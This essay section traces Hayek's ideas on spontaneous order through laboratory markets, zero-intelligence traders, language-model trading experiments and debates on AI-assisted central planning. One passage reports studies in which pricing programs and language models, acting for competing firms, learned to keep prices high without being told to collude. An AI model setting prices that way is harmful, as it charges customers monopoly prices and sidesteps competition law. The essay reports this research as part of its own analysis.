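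Schelling's model also shows only one way that segregation could have arisen. In American cities, property deeds that barred black buyers and, from the 1930s, federal mortgage policy deliberately segregated neighbourhoods. The model suggests that repealing such measures will not by itself integrate those neighbourhoods.

### Cheats, armies and Acts of Parliament

The economist Viktor Vanberg found in 1986 that Hayek's selection argument gives two explanations for why rules spread. Hayek sometimes says that rules spread because they benefit the people who follow them, and sometimes because they benefit the group. These explanations conflict when a rule benefits the group but disadvantages each member who follows it.

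In a hypothetical village of 100 traders, anyone who keeps his word when he could profit by breaking it gives up 1 and adds 3 to the village's trade, which all 100 share equally. Each trader gains 2 if everyone is honest and nothing if everyone cheats, so an honest village should grow faster than a dishonest one. But a single cheat among 99 honest traders gains 2.97, while each of the others gains 1.97. If people copy whoever is doing best, they will copy the cheat, and honesty will disappear from the village unless honest villages can replace dishonest ones faster than cheating spreads within villages.

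Hayek knew that some rules need enforcement because each person would gain by ignoring them. A fine of more than 1 would make honesty the better choice, but someone has to catch the cheat and collect the fine, and Hayek accepted that this requires an organisation. His theory then has to assume a fairly honest government to explain how honesty spread. Vanberg's objection is weaker against conventions like driving on the left, which nobody gains by breaking alone.

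In 1982 Gray defended Hayek's theory against critics who said it required blind submission to whatever had evolved, arguing that spontaneous order was an explanatory idea that contained no values. In later work he rejected the theory's evolutionary part, objecting that Hayek had identified no mechanism comparable to the inheritance of genes and that which traditions survive often depends on conquest and state power.

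Hayek's own account of history supports this objection. He blamed strong governments for the fall of Rome and for halting progress in China, but he also wrote that state socialism prevailed in Egypt for about two thousand years. If survival is evidence that rules are good, those two thousand years are strong evidence in favor of Egypt's rules.

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi, Michael's elder brother, argued that free markets had not grown by themselves and called the laissez-faire economy "the product of deliberate state action". In England, Parliament passed thousands of Acts enclosing common land, and an 1834 law cut poor relief so that people would have to take whatever work there was. Polanyi thought the later restrictions on markets had "started in a spontaneous way", as people tried to protect themselves from the effects of free markets. Dale thinks Polanyi and Hayek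 both treated the side they favoured as natural, and so paid too little attention to who held power.

Hayek had an answer to Polanyi. He held that an order can be spontaneous even if legislators deliberately made all its rules, because the result still depends on circumstances they did not know. Parliament enclosed the fields without deciding what a bushel of wheat would cost in 1850. Hayek was right about this, and it defends the claim that markets coordinate people without a plan. It does not help the selection argument, because a law that Parliament made in 1834 had not been tested by centuries of competition between groups. And if Polanyi was right about the factory laws, Hayek should have respected them as he did other things that had grown without design.

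### How to reform a rule

Hayek denied ever inferring that traditions were good because they had survived. In *The Fatal Conceit* he quotes Bertrand Russell's objection that, if evolutionary ethics were sound, we ought not to care what course evolution takes, since whatever happens must be best. He replied that he did not think inherited traditions were "necessarily" good, any more than cockroaches were. In the 1967 essay he had said that no reputable author, Smith included, believed that people's interests were in harmony without institutions to reconcile them.

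Hayek made the more limited claim that a large part of mankind would fall into poverty and die without certain traditions. That is a strong reason to keep property and contract in some form, but no reason to keep every detail of them, such as a rule that gives the whole estate to the eldest son.

He also argued that an understanding of cultural evolution should shift the burden of proof to people who want to change an established rule. But he added that economic analysis must show how rules that arose spontaneously promote survival, partly because governments have so often interfered with their evolution. A rule's age then matters much less than the analysis, since age adds little to the case for a rule shown to be useful and is a poor defence of one shown to do harm.

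Hayek left room for deliberate reform. A section of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* is titled "Why grown law requires correction by legislation". According to Econlib's *F.A. Hayek*, he recognised that judge-made law may come to favour a ruling elite, and that legislation may then be the only practicable remedy. His examples included the law between master and servant and between landlord and tenant, where one party had largely shaped the rules.

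Hayek thought that reformers should work piecemeal, testing each rule against the others that people accept, because nobody can judge a whole tradition from outside it. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, a review of *The Fatal Conceit*, recommends the book as required reading but finds it not very helpful for anyone who wants clear advice.

Slavery is a hard case for this method. It lasted for thousands of years and flourished in the Greek and Roman societies that Hayek credits with the foundations of private property. A defender of slavery could have said in 1780 that the burden of proof lay with the abolitionists. The abolitionists could have met that burden on Hayek's terms by pointing out that their opponents already believed a person should own what he earns. That argument was available for centuries before enough people with the power to change the law were willing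 to apply it to slaves.

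## Markets whose traders are machines, 1982 to 2026

Menger's traders and Hayek's manufacturers think about what they are doing, though none of them plans the result. Economists can test how much the result depends on that thinking by running a market with human traders and then running it again with programs in their place. In some markets, programs that choose prices at random do almost as well as people. In others, traders have to work out from a price what somebody else knows, and the AI models tested in early 2026 often failed to do so.

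### Vernon Smith's test of Hayek

In a real market, nobody can see what a good is worth to each buyer, so it is hard to check whether goods reach the people who value them most. Experimenters solve this by choosing the values themselves and giving them to students on private cards. One student reads that the experimenter will pay her 10 for a unit of a nameless good, so she earns 10 minus the price she pays for it. Another reads that a unit will cost him 3, so he earns the price he sells it for minus 3.

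Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, describe two early experiments. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin had traders meet at random and haggle. Prices were volatile, and the traders achieved only part of the possible gains from trade. In 1962 Vernon Smith had traders announce their bids and offers to everyone, which economists call a double auction. Prices soon approached the level at which buyers wanted as many units as sellers offered.

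Suppose three buyers value a unit at 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers have costs of 3, 6 and 9. The group gains the most, 9, when the buyers at 10 and 8 buy from the sellers at 3 and 6. Any price between 6 and 8 leads to this result. Economists divide the gain that traders achieve by the largest possible gain and call the result allocative efficiency. If the buyer at 5 instead buys from the seller at 3, and the buyer at 10 buys from the seller at 6, the gain is 2 + 4 = 6. The buyer at 8 then faces only the seller at 9, so trade stops, and efficiency is 67%. If all three buyers and all three sellers traded, the gain would be only 5, or 56%.

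The price does not affect the score. When the buyer at 10 buys from the seller at 3, they gain 7 between them whether the price is 4 or 9. At 4 the buyer gets most of the gain, and at 9 the seller does.

In *Markets as Economizers of Information* (1982, reprinted 1991), Vernon Smith reviewed twenty years of laboratory markets as a test of what he called the Hayek hypothesis. *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, by Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, defines this as the claim that people can realise the gains from trade even though each knows little beyond his own circumstances and nobody directs the market. Smith found strong support for it. At about the same time, economic theorists showed that two active buyers and two active sellers can be enough for a competitive result.

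Al-Ubaydli and his co-authors later reviewed experiments that used more realistic settings or people other than students. These mostly supported Hayek too, though in some, using experienced traders or publicizing prices more widely reduced the gains. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that prices still converged when all traders could see each other's values and costs, but not when traders had market power.

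Hayek thought that people discover how much they value things partly through competition, as when a biscuit-tin maker has to work out what tin is worth to him. Vernon Smith's experiments left out this part of the argument, because he gave each student a card stating her limit.

### Traders that bid at random

After the stock market crash of 1987, many people blamed automated trading programs. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that he doubted this and set up a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students first traded by keyboard, six as buyers and six as sellers. Theory predicted a price between 82 and 86 dollars, and prices quickly settled in the low eighties. He then had the students write programs to trade for them. Prices in that market began near 100 and also reached the predicted range, but they fluctuated more.

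The students wanted to compete against a program by their teacher, so Sunder and his colleague Dhananjay Gode wrote one that was a single line long. A seller's program asked a random price between its cost and 200 dollars, and a buyer's program bid a random price between 0 and its value. The programs had no memory and no rule for earning more. Prices varied more than in the other markets but came close to the predicted level, and efficiency was around 99%, about the same as with people. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for errors that might explain this and found many bugs, but none changed the result.

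Gode and Sunder's *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) compared three kinds of trader under five patterns of supply and demand, according to Ladley's *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012). Business students reached efficiencies close to 99%, and so did programs that traded at random but could not make losing trades. Random programs that could make losing trades reached about 90%, and their prices did not converge.

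The small market of three buyers and three sellers illustrates why random bidding can work. Suppose one buyer and one seller meet at a time, the buyer bids at random between 0 and his value *v*, the seller asks at random between her cost *c* and 12, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The chance that they trade is

$$P(v,c)=\frac{(v-c)^2}{2v(12-c)}$$

for any pair in which the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost. The buyer at 10 and the seller at 3 have a 27% chance at each meeting. For the buyer at 5 and the same seller, it is about 4%, and for the buyer at 10 and the seller at 9 it is less than 2%. Pairs with more to gain therefore tend to trade before other pairs can get in their way. If meetings continue until no profitable trade remains, the average gain is about 8.5 out of 9, or 94%.

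Gode and Sunder worked out a simple case in which one pair ought to trade and an unlimited number of other buyers and sellers ought not to, and found that expected efficiency never fell below about 80%. Gary Becker had anticipated their work in 1962 by showing that demand falls as prices rise even if shoppers choose at random. Someone who arbitrarily spends half her money on bread and half on milk will buy less bread when its price doubles.

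The rule against losing trades matters. If all three buyers and all three sellers had to trade, and the last seller's cost were 20 instead of 9, the group would lose 6 overall. The rule is simple, but it requires each program to have the right value or cost.

### What the random programs did not have to find out

Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction rather than the motives or intelligence of the traders. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, objected that the average price in such markets can be far from the predicted price when supply and demand are not symmetrical. Suppose ten sellers each have one unit that cost them 10, and five buyers each value a unit at 100. Only five sellers can make a sale, so competition between sellers should push the price down towards 10. But if buyers bid at random up to 100 and sellers ask at random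 up to 200, pairs that trade will agree on about 55 on average. A public auction would lower this somewhat, because buyers would deal with the cheapest seller. All five buyers still get a unit, so efficiency is 100% even though the price is well above 10.

The error would matter less if prices only divided the gains, but people elsewhere would also respond to the price. At 55, they would use the good more sparingly even though half of it is unsold.

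Gjerstad and Shachat doubt that prices converged at all in the original simulations. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices, a measure of how widely they vary, was 8.53 with random programs, 1.70 with people and 1.74 with a program that used a simple method of learning from earlier bids and trades. They ask whether anyone would say that the price of wheat had converged if the first buyer of the morning paid $624, the next $371 and the third $736, and the same thing happened every day.

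Gjerstad and Shachat also object to the treatment of the rule against losing trades, which Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint and considered part of the market's discipline. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than he has, but it cannot stop him from bidding more than the good is worth to him, because it has no information about that value. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the rule describes how traders behave, and that the traders' own sense of what is worth buying accounts for much of the efficiency. This seems right, because the experimenters gave every program, as a number, what Hayek's buyers knew from their own circumstances.

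The auction's rules also have some effect. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the experiment and found that its results depend crucially on a rule that other researchers had overlooked. Gode and Sunder had cancelled all outstanding bids and offers after each trade, which gave every program a fresh chance to name a price.

Cliff and Bruten proposed programs that bid partly at random but adjust through a simple form of learning, and their prices came much closer to those of human traders. Cliff's *ZIP60* cites a 2001 experiment in which such programs outperformed human traders in the same market. A program needs very little intelligence to trade as well as a person once someone has supplied the values.

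Suppose the experimenter swaps two buyers' cards, so that the one who valued a unit at 5 now values it at 10 and the other way round. The same programs will now usually deliver a unit to the buyer who went without before, and the average efficiency will still be 94%, as it would be if the values came from dice. An efficient market delivers goods to the buyers with the highest values, which in a real economy partly reflect who owns what. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) defines a market participant as any entity that can process information, make decisions and act on economic principles such as supply and demand. AI agents fit this definition, but the definition leaves out wants, which explain why anybody would care that a market was efficient.

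### Language models with private information

Each of Gode and Sunder's programs had all the information it needed. Stock traders often don't, because someone else may know something that would change their minds, and they can learn it only by watching that person trade. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, can learn what other traders know by watching them trade.

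His markets have three traders, who buy and sell a share that pays 1 if a company's profits pass a certain level and nothing if they don't. The price therefore works as a probability. Three independent signals, each equally likely to be yes or no, determine the answer. An example is whether sales in one country will exceed a million. The traders know the rule that connects the signals to the answer, but none of them sees all the signals. They trade in turn with an automatic market maker, which sets the price of a yes share at

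$$p=\frac{e^{\eta q_Y}}{e^{\eta q_Y}+e^{\eta q_N}}$$

where *q*Y and *q*N are the numbers of yes and no shares that traders hold, and *η* is 0.01. Buying 110 yes shares moves the price from 0.5 to 0.75. A trader who thinks the chance of yes is 0.75 should stop there, since any further share would cost more than he expects it to pay.

In the easiest setting, the answer is yes if at least two of the three signals are yes, and here all three are. The first trader sees a yes signal and moves the price to 0.75. The second trader, who also has a yes signal, can infer from that price that the first signal was yes, and moves the price to 1.

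In the hardest setting, the answer is yes only if *exactly* two signals are yes. All three are yes again, so the true answer is no. Each trader sees the other two traders' signals. The first trader sees two yeses but cannot tell whether his own signal is yes, so he sets the price at 0.5. He would have set it at 0 if he had seen two noes, so everybody now knows that the second and third signals are not both no. The second trader also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third signal had been no, he would have known that his own was yes, which together with the first makes exactly two, and he would have moved the price to 1. The third trader can therefore conclude from the unchanged price that his own signal is yes, and he should move the price to 0 because all three are yes.

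Hayek's solder maker only needs to know that tin costs more, but the third trader also has to ask why the second trader did nothing. Theory predicts that fully rational traders will reach the right price in every setting.

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. He formed twelve teams, some with three copies of one model and some with a mix of models. In April he ran 576 more with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. The table gives the median price of the true outcome in January, and the share of markets that finished within 0.1 of the truth for January's four most capable teams and for the April models.

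| Setting | When the answer is yes | Actual signals | Median price of the true outcome, January | Close to the truth, best January teams | Close to the truth, April models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two yeses | Three yeses | Almost 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | Three yeses | Two yeses, one no | Almost 1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | Three yeses | Three yeses | 0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
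| Very hard | Exactly two yeses | Three yeses | 0.5 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

A median price of 0.5 predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. The medium setting is easier than the hard one because the trader who sees the no can tell at once that the answer is no.

The newer models did better except in the hardest setting, where they mainly made a different kind of mistake. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of the hardest markets ended with a price within 0.1 of the wrong answer. For the April models this fell to 10.4%, but two thirds of their markets finished near 0.5. Such prices are safer for the traders, but just as useless to someone who wants to learn the answer from them.

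Galanis compares this with experiments on people. The hardest setting is a version of a puzzle in which each person sees the others' dirty faces but not his own. Human subjects also do much worse on the puzzle as it requires more steps of reasoning. In a separate session, the January models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately, yet none of the comments they wrote while trading suggested that they had recognised it. Galanis also cites a study of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of what individual traders privately knew.

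Several changes made no measurable difference, including longer trading, public comments, and a summary of earlier markets. Models with higher scores on a general index of AI ability did make fewer extreme errors. Intelligence matters more here than in Gode and Sunder's auction because the traders have to interpret one another's actions. But each of these markets had only three traders, who always traded in the same order. Developers have also released more capable models since April, so the limit may not last.

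Other researchers have looked for speculative bubbles. Galanis reports that language models in a 2025 experiment priced an asset close to its true value in a setting where people regularly produce a bubble, while a 2026 study found that some models did speculate and that advanced models exploited weaker ones. Bubbles do not require much reasoning. Ladley describes a 2006 model by Duffy and Ünver in which programs that traded almost at random, with prices partly anchored to earlier ones, reproduced the rise and crash of prices seen in human experiments.

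### Programs that learn not to compete

The cloth mill in the example about Adam Smith's merchant sold 100 yards at 10 shillings, but without rivals it could earn more, 490 shillings, by selling 70 yards at 13. Suppose two such mills share the market equally and each uses a program to set its price every week. At 13 shillings, each earns 245 a week. If one program cuts its price slightly, its mill gets all the customers and earns almost 490 that week. But if the other program responds by charging 7 shillings for the next two weeks, and the first has to match it, the mills sell 130 yards a week between them and each earns only 65 a week. Over the three weeks, the mill that cut its price earns about 620 shillings, but it would have earned 735 by staying at 13. A program that repeats whatever has earned most will learn to keep its price at 13, and customers will pay what a monopolist would have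 charged.

Emilio Calvano and three colleagues found behaviour like this in simulations they published in 2020. Their programs learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and, unlike Adam Smith's town merchants, did not need to meet or communicate, because they could observe one another's prices.

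Similar results have appeared in simulated financial markets. If several speculators know that a share is too cheap, competition should make them buy until the price reflects what they know. Galanis cites a 2025 paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which programs that learn from experience buy less than this, so each earns more and the price is less informative. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two causes, the threat of retaliation, as with the mills, and a flaw in how the programs learn. A program that loses money on a large order may stop placing large orders and so never discover that they are usually profitable. If all the programs share this flaw, they will all trade too cautiously, as if they had agreed to. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino consider it an advantage that AI agents' strategies can be copied perfectly, but copying would also spread such a flaw to every trader who used the same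 program.

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo studied programs that act as dealers, quoting prices to customers who may be better informed. These programs also charged more than the competitive price, though the markup shrank as the number of dealers grew. Galanis calls this a failure to learn competitive pricing, which is a more accurate term than collusion if no program is punishing another for cutting its price.

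In these simulations, programs can practise for a very long time in simple markets that hardly change, whereas real sellers face shifting demand and new rivals. There is some evidence from real markets. A study of German petrol stations found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted pricing software, though the researchers had to infer from patterns in price changes which stations used it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that language models setting prices for competing firms also arrived at high prices without being told to collude, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were.

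High prices of this kind are a spontaneous order. They are hard to address under competition law, which generally prohibits agreements between firms rather than high prices themselves. A regulator could still change the conditions that produce them, for example by limiting how quickly programs may respond to a rival's price.

### Conventions among language models

In 2025 Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language models could settle on a convention without an agreement, as Hume's two rowers did. They repeatedly paired agents at random within groups of 24 to 200. Each agent in a pair chose a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a list. Both gained points if they chose the same name and lost points if they didn't, and each then saw the other's choice. An agent had a record of only its own last few rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

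At first the agents mostly failed to match. After a number of rounds, nearly all of them were using one name, although none had any information about the whole group. The feedback is the same as on a footpath. A name that has succeeded a little more often appears in more agents' records, so more of them choose it again.

The groups settled on some names much more often than chance would predict, even when a single agent with no record of earlier rounds showed no preference among the names. The bias developed as the agents responded to one another, so a developer who tested each agent separately would have missed it. Similarly, nobody could have predicted the segregation of Schelling's street from how the families felt at the start.

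The researchers also added agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched to it. The number needed varied widely with the model and the names. In a comparable experiment with people in 2018, a committed minority needed to make up about a quarter of the group.

The experiment suggests that the process Hume described does not require people to take part. It cannot show that conventions would arise without any human contribution, because the language models had learned from text that people wrote. The agents also matched names because the researchers had awarded points for it, whereas Hume's rowers follow their convention because both want to cross the water.

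## Whether AI could replace dispersed decisions with central ones, 1967 to 2026

The programs in these experiments traded on behalf of separate buyers and sellers. Oskar Lange suggested in *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, two years after his death, that a planner with a powerful enough computer might not need the trading at all. Lange wrote that if he could answer Hayek again he would say "so what's the trouble?", because planners could put their equations into an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. He thought of the market as a computing device from before the electronic age.

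### Lange's computer

In Lange's 1936 scheme, a board would find the price of steel by trial and error, and factories would have to cope with each wrong price along the way. Lange later argued that a computer with the supply and demand equations would find the right price directly, and that nobody would gain or lose money in the process. He still saw uses for markets, since some economies might be too complex for any computer, and he saw no point in replacing the shops where socialist countries already sold consumer goods.

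But the computer needs information that the board didn't. The board found the price by watching for shortages and surpluses, whereas somebody has to tell the computer how much steel managers would want at 80, at 100 and at 128. Lange doesn't explain who would know this, and a manager who has never paid 128 for steel may not know it himself.

Lange thought the computer could guide long-term investment in a way no market ever had. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, but a large investment changes those conditions. For example, he said, building a television industry creates the demand for television sets. He wanted planners to choose what the plan should maximise, such as the growth of national income. The computer would then work out a "shadow price" for each material, which is how much one more unit of it would add to the quantity being maximised.

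Suppose a tractor takes 2 tonnes of steel and a month of work, a loom takes 1 tonne and a month, and the planners have 100 tonnes of steel and 80 months of work. If they value a tractor at 3 and a loom at 2, the best plan is 20 tractors and 60 looms, and the shadow price of steel is 1. If they value a tractor at 5 and still value a loom at 2, the best plan is 50 tractors and no looms, and the shadow price of steel is 2.5. A computer can solve either problem instantly, but only after somebody decides how much tractors and looms are worth.

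The Soviet Union had already considered planning by computer. Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the authorities in 1962, which alarmed Washington so much that the CIA set up a special task force, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*. The Soviet government never built the network as he had imagined it. *Information and Economics* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 1996) extended Lange's argument and claimed that modern information technology made an efficient and fair planned economy possible. *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* (Samothrakis, 2024) reports renewed interest in the idea. *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) says that the debate keeps reopening, arguably because neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle.

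### Acemoglu's question and a theorem

In 2023 the economist Daron Acemoglu asked on Twitter whether Hayek would be happy with central planning if planners' computing power improved tremendously. He added that a planner who could collect all the necessary information could do many bad things with it. Albrecht (2023), in *How Much Information Do Markets Require?*, quotes both remarks and replies that computing power was never the main issue.

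Albrecht measures information using a method developed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In his example, three buyers value a good at 3, 2 and 1 dollars, and three sellers have costs of 0, 1 and 2. To convince everyone that the right price is 1.50, an oracle who knows all this announces the price and tells each person whether to trade. Each person can check the instruction against his own value or cost. This takes six numbers, the price and five instructions, because the sixth instruction follows from the others. Mount and Reiter proved in 1974 that no arrangement with efficient results needs less information than a competitive market, and Jordan proved in 1982 that every other such arrangement needs more.

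Albrecht points out that computers cannot change this ranking. It matters less, though, when information costs little to collect. In 1945, a planner who needed fifty times as many reports as a market might have needed fifty times as many clerks. A modern retailer records every sale anyway. The theorems also count only what people need to check that an outcome is efficient, not the work of finding one.

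Pooling information sometimes works much better than trading on it. The three AI traders in Galanis's hardest markets usually missed the right price, but a single model that saw all three signals could have found it by counting them.

### Who should own the cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI will favour this kind of pooling. They use Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore's theory of the firm, in which ownership matters because no contract can cover everything.

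One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort. The parties first agree who will own the cafés, then each decides how much effort to make, and finally they bargain over the earnings. A manager who owns her café can carry on alone if the bargaining fails, so she has more reason to learn about her customers. A headquarters that owns both cafés can make them work together.

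The model divides the earnings by the Shapley value, which credits each party with what its arrival adds, averaged over every order in which the three could arrive. A manager arrives last in a third of the orders, and her effort adds the same amount in those cases whoever owns the cafés. In one order out of six, only headquarters has arrived before her. In the remaining half, she arrives before headquarters and can earn only what she would make alone.

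Let the return on a little more effort be 1 when she works with headquarters and has only her own café. The coordination gain *λ* is how many times larger that return becomes when headquarters controls both cafés. Her local autonomy *α* is the fraction of the return that she could earn alone in a café she owns. If headquarters owns the cafés, she expects *λ*/6 from the cases where ownership matters, because without headquarters she has no café. If she owns her café, she expects 1/6 + *α*/2. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when

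$$\frac{\lambda}{6} > \frac{1}{6}+\frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda > 1+3\alpha$$

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés. The first proposition is that central ownership produces a larger surplus whenever *λ* exceeds 1 + 3*α*. If *α* is 0.3, the threshold is 1.9, so coordination has to almost double the return on a manager's effort.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If *λ* were 1.5, the managers would try less hard under central ownership, but the chain might still do better if the extra effort at headquarters mattered enough.

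The second proposition covers knowledge that nobody can transfer, which is how Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent Hayek's argument. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, each manager's knowledge of her customers stays in her head, and her café produces nothing without it. When headquarters works with only one manager, it can't use the other café, so there is nothing to coordinate. With *α* at 0.3, the manager then expects about 0.17 under central ownership and 0.32 if she owns her café, while headquarters has the same incentive in both cases. The surplus is therefore larger when the managers own the cafés, however large *λ* is. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, the first proposition applies instead.

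The third proposition allows for a headquarters that cannot keep up. If there are *N* similar managers and headquarters can process only *K* cafés at a time, central ownership is better whenever

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With ten managers and *α* still at 0.3, the threshold is about 6.8 if headquarters can process two cafés and about 1.4 if it can process all ten. The second figure is lower than the 1.9 for two managers because a manager with nine colleagues is more likely to arrive after headquarters but before the last colleague, and coordination counts in those cases. Like the first condition, this one is sufficient but not necessary.

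The threshold is very high partly because of a severe assumption. In those intermediate cases, the formula treats a café that headquarters has no time for as if it had closed, so its manager gains nothing by joining headquarters. If the eight neglected cafés kept operating without coordination, the threshold would be about 2.8 instead of 6.8. More processing power would still favour central ownership, but by less.

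Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate *λ* or *α* for any real firm. Their model is also further from Hayek than its second proposition suggests. All three parties work together whoever owns the cafés, so ownership affects only how much effort they make beforehand. However diligent Hayek's manufacturers were, a planner would still have to find out which of them could manage without tin. The model explains when a chain should own its shops, but a country differs from a chain in more than size. The model also has no market prices, so it cannot compare a planner with a price system.

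### Learning what people cannot explain

The argument depends on AI being able to transfer tacit knowledge, know-how that people can use but cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Earlier software needed somebody to write down the rules, so it could not do what nobody could explain, whereas machine learning needs only examples of people doing the task well.

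Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of more than 5,000 customer support staff whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant had learned from recorded conversations, including those handled by the best staff. Staff with the assistant solved about 15% more problems an hour on average, with novices gaining most and the most experienced gaining little. The assistant passed some of the best staff's skill to their colleagues without the best staff having to explain what they did, but the people answering customers still made the decisions.

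The knowledge in some of Hayek's other examples was never hard to put into words. A sensor can report an idle machine, and a tracker can report which side of a flooded river a lorry is on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that Hayek's shopkeeper once knew more than a distant executive about half-empty lorries and surplus stock, and that Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, Arkansas, may now know more than the shopkeeper.

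Data on what someone would do is harder to collect than data on what he has done. The biscuit-tin maker in the earlier example switched to cardboard when tin passed 105. If tin had never cost that much, there would be no record of his decision, and he might not have thought about it. An AI could estimate his limit from the price of cardboard and how quickly biscuits go stale, and it might come close. But if it estimated 125, a planner using that figure would send him tin costing 120, which he would not have bought. Whether such errors matter depends on how often they happen and how quickly somebody notices.

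Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI does worse on rare cases that hardly appear in its training data, and that very personal tastes may stay hard to predict. They add that their chapter assumes an AI that can do all human cognitive work, which leaves little room for such limits. Physical limits would remain, since a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth before avoiding a rock. People might also insist on human judges or therapists even if machines did the job as well.

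### Cookies and satellites

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence of centralisation mostly in shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to give away samples. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and central buyers, rather than store managers, decided what each store stocked.

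Single-store businesses accounted for about half of American retail sales and jobs in 1977 and about a third in 2007. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Firms that invested more in information technology grew larger.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that these trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. Nearly all of them began before language models, so they are evidence about earlier technologies such as databases and satellites. A firm's size is also weak evidence of where it makes decisions, because a large company can leave many decisions to its branches. Mrs. Fields and Walmart are better evidence of that, but they are only two cases. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite Anthropic's 2025 experiment in which a language model made the decisions for a small online store. The model made some absurd choices and failed to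 earn a profit, though later models may do much better.

### Knowledge at headquarters

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the published discussion of the chapter, points out that a café chain keeps much of its tacit knowledge at headquarters, where people know about marketing and supply chains. Many of the local decisions are already in the franchise manual. If AI can copy what headquarters knows, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as the chain does, and could then leave the chain.

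A manager with a good AI system earns more on her own, which means a higher *α* in the model. If *α* rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the threshold for *λ* rises from 1.9 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit that AI can have this effect, but think large coordination gains will usually outweigh it. Goldfarb replies that independent sellers can share those gains through platforms such as Shopify, which handle payments and logistics and leave the business decisions to the sellers. He also has "quibbles" about the leap from the model to conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

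His argument requires that many people have access to powerful AI. Goldfarb notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024, and that it had spread faster than computers or the internet did. But millions of people can use a service that a few companies control, and those companies can raise its price or withdraw it.

In July 2026, Acemoglu was undecided about whether AI could replace dispersed decisions with central ones. He said in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026) that the large-model approach is centralising, because a developer gathers all the data it can into one model. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that many large American companies already use open models, which anyone can copy and run, and which some people say are only nine months behind the best private ones.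 Cowen thought that such models centralise knowledge but not power. Acemoglu gave roughly a 30% chance to a future in which such competition keeps model developers from capturing most of the gains, and said he was making the number up. If Cowen is right about open models, the café owner would not have to stay in the chain for its AI, though she would still need its brand and supply contracts.

### What a data set leaves out

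In a 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. His followers now use this argument more than the argument about computation. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) quotes Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke, who write that prices "don't exist like facts about the physical world" for a computer to collect, because they arise from competitive bidding. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (2024), Davidson uses "information" for what is already known, which AI collects well, and "knowledge" for what people find out only by acting.

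Albrecht gives the example of the iPhone. Before Apple sold it, no data set recorded how many people would pay for one. Apple's managers did not know either, but they could guess and risk the company's money on the guess. An AI could have guessed too, perhaps better than they did. So the argument shows that somebody has to test new ideas, not that machines cannot have them.

Planners can run tests. A chain with ten cafés can try ten recipes and keep the one that sells, as large retailers do constantly. But in a market, people can also try ideas the planner thinks are wrong. If every proposal needs the approval of one office with one AI system, nobody will discover which ideas it was wrong to reject. A planner could avoid this by funding rivals who disagree with him and letting them keep their profits, but that would restore much of the market.

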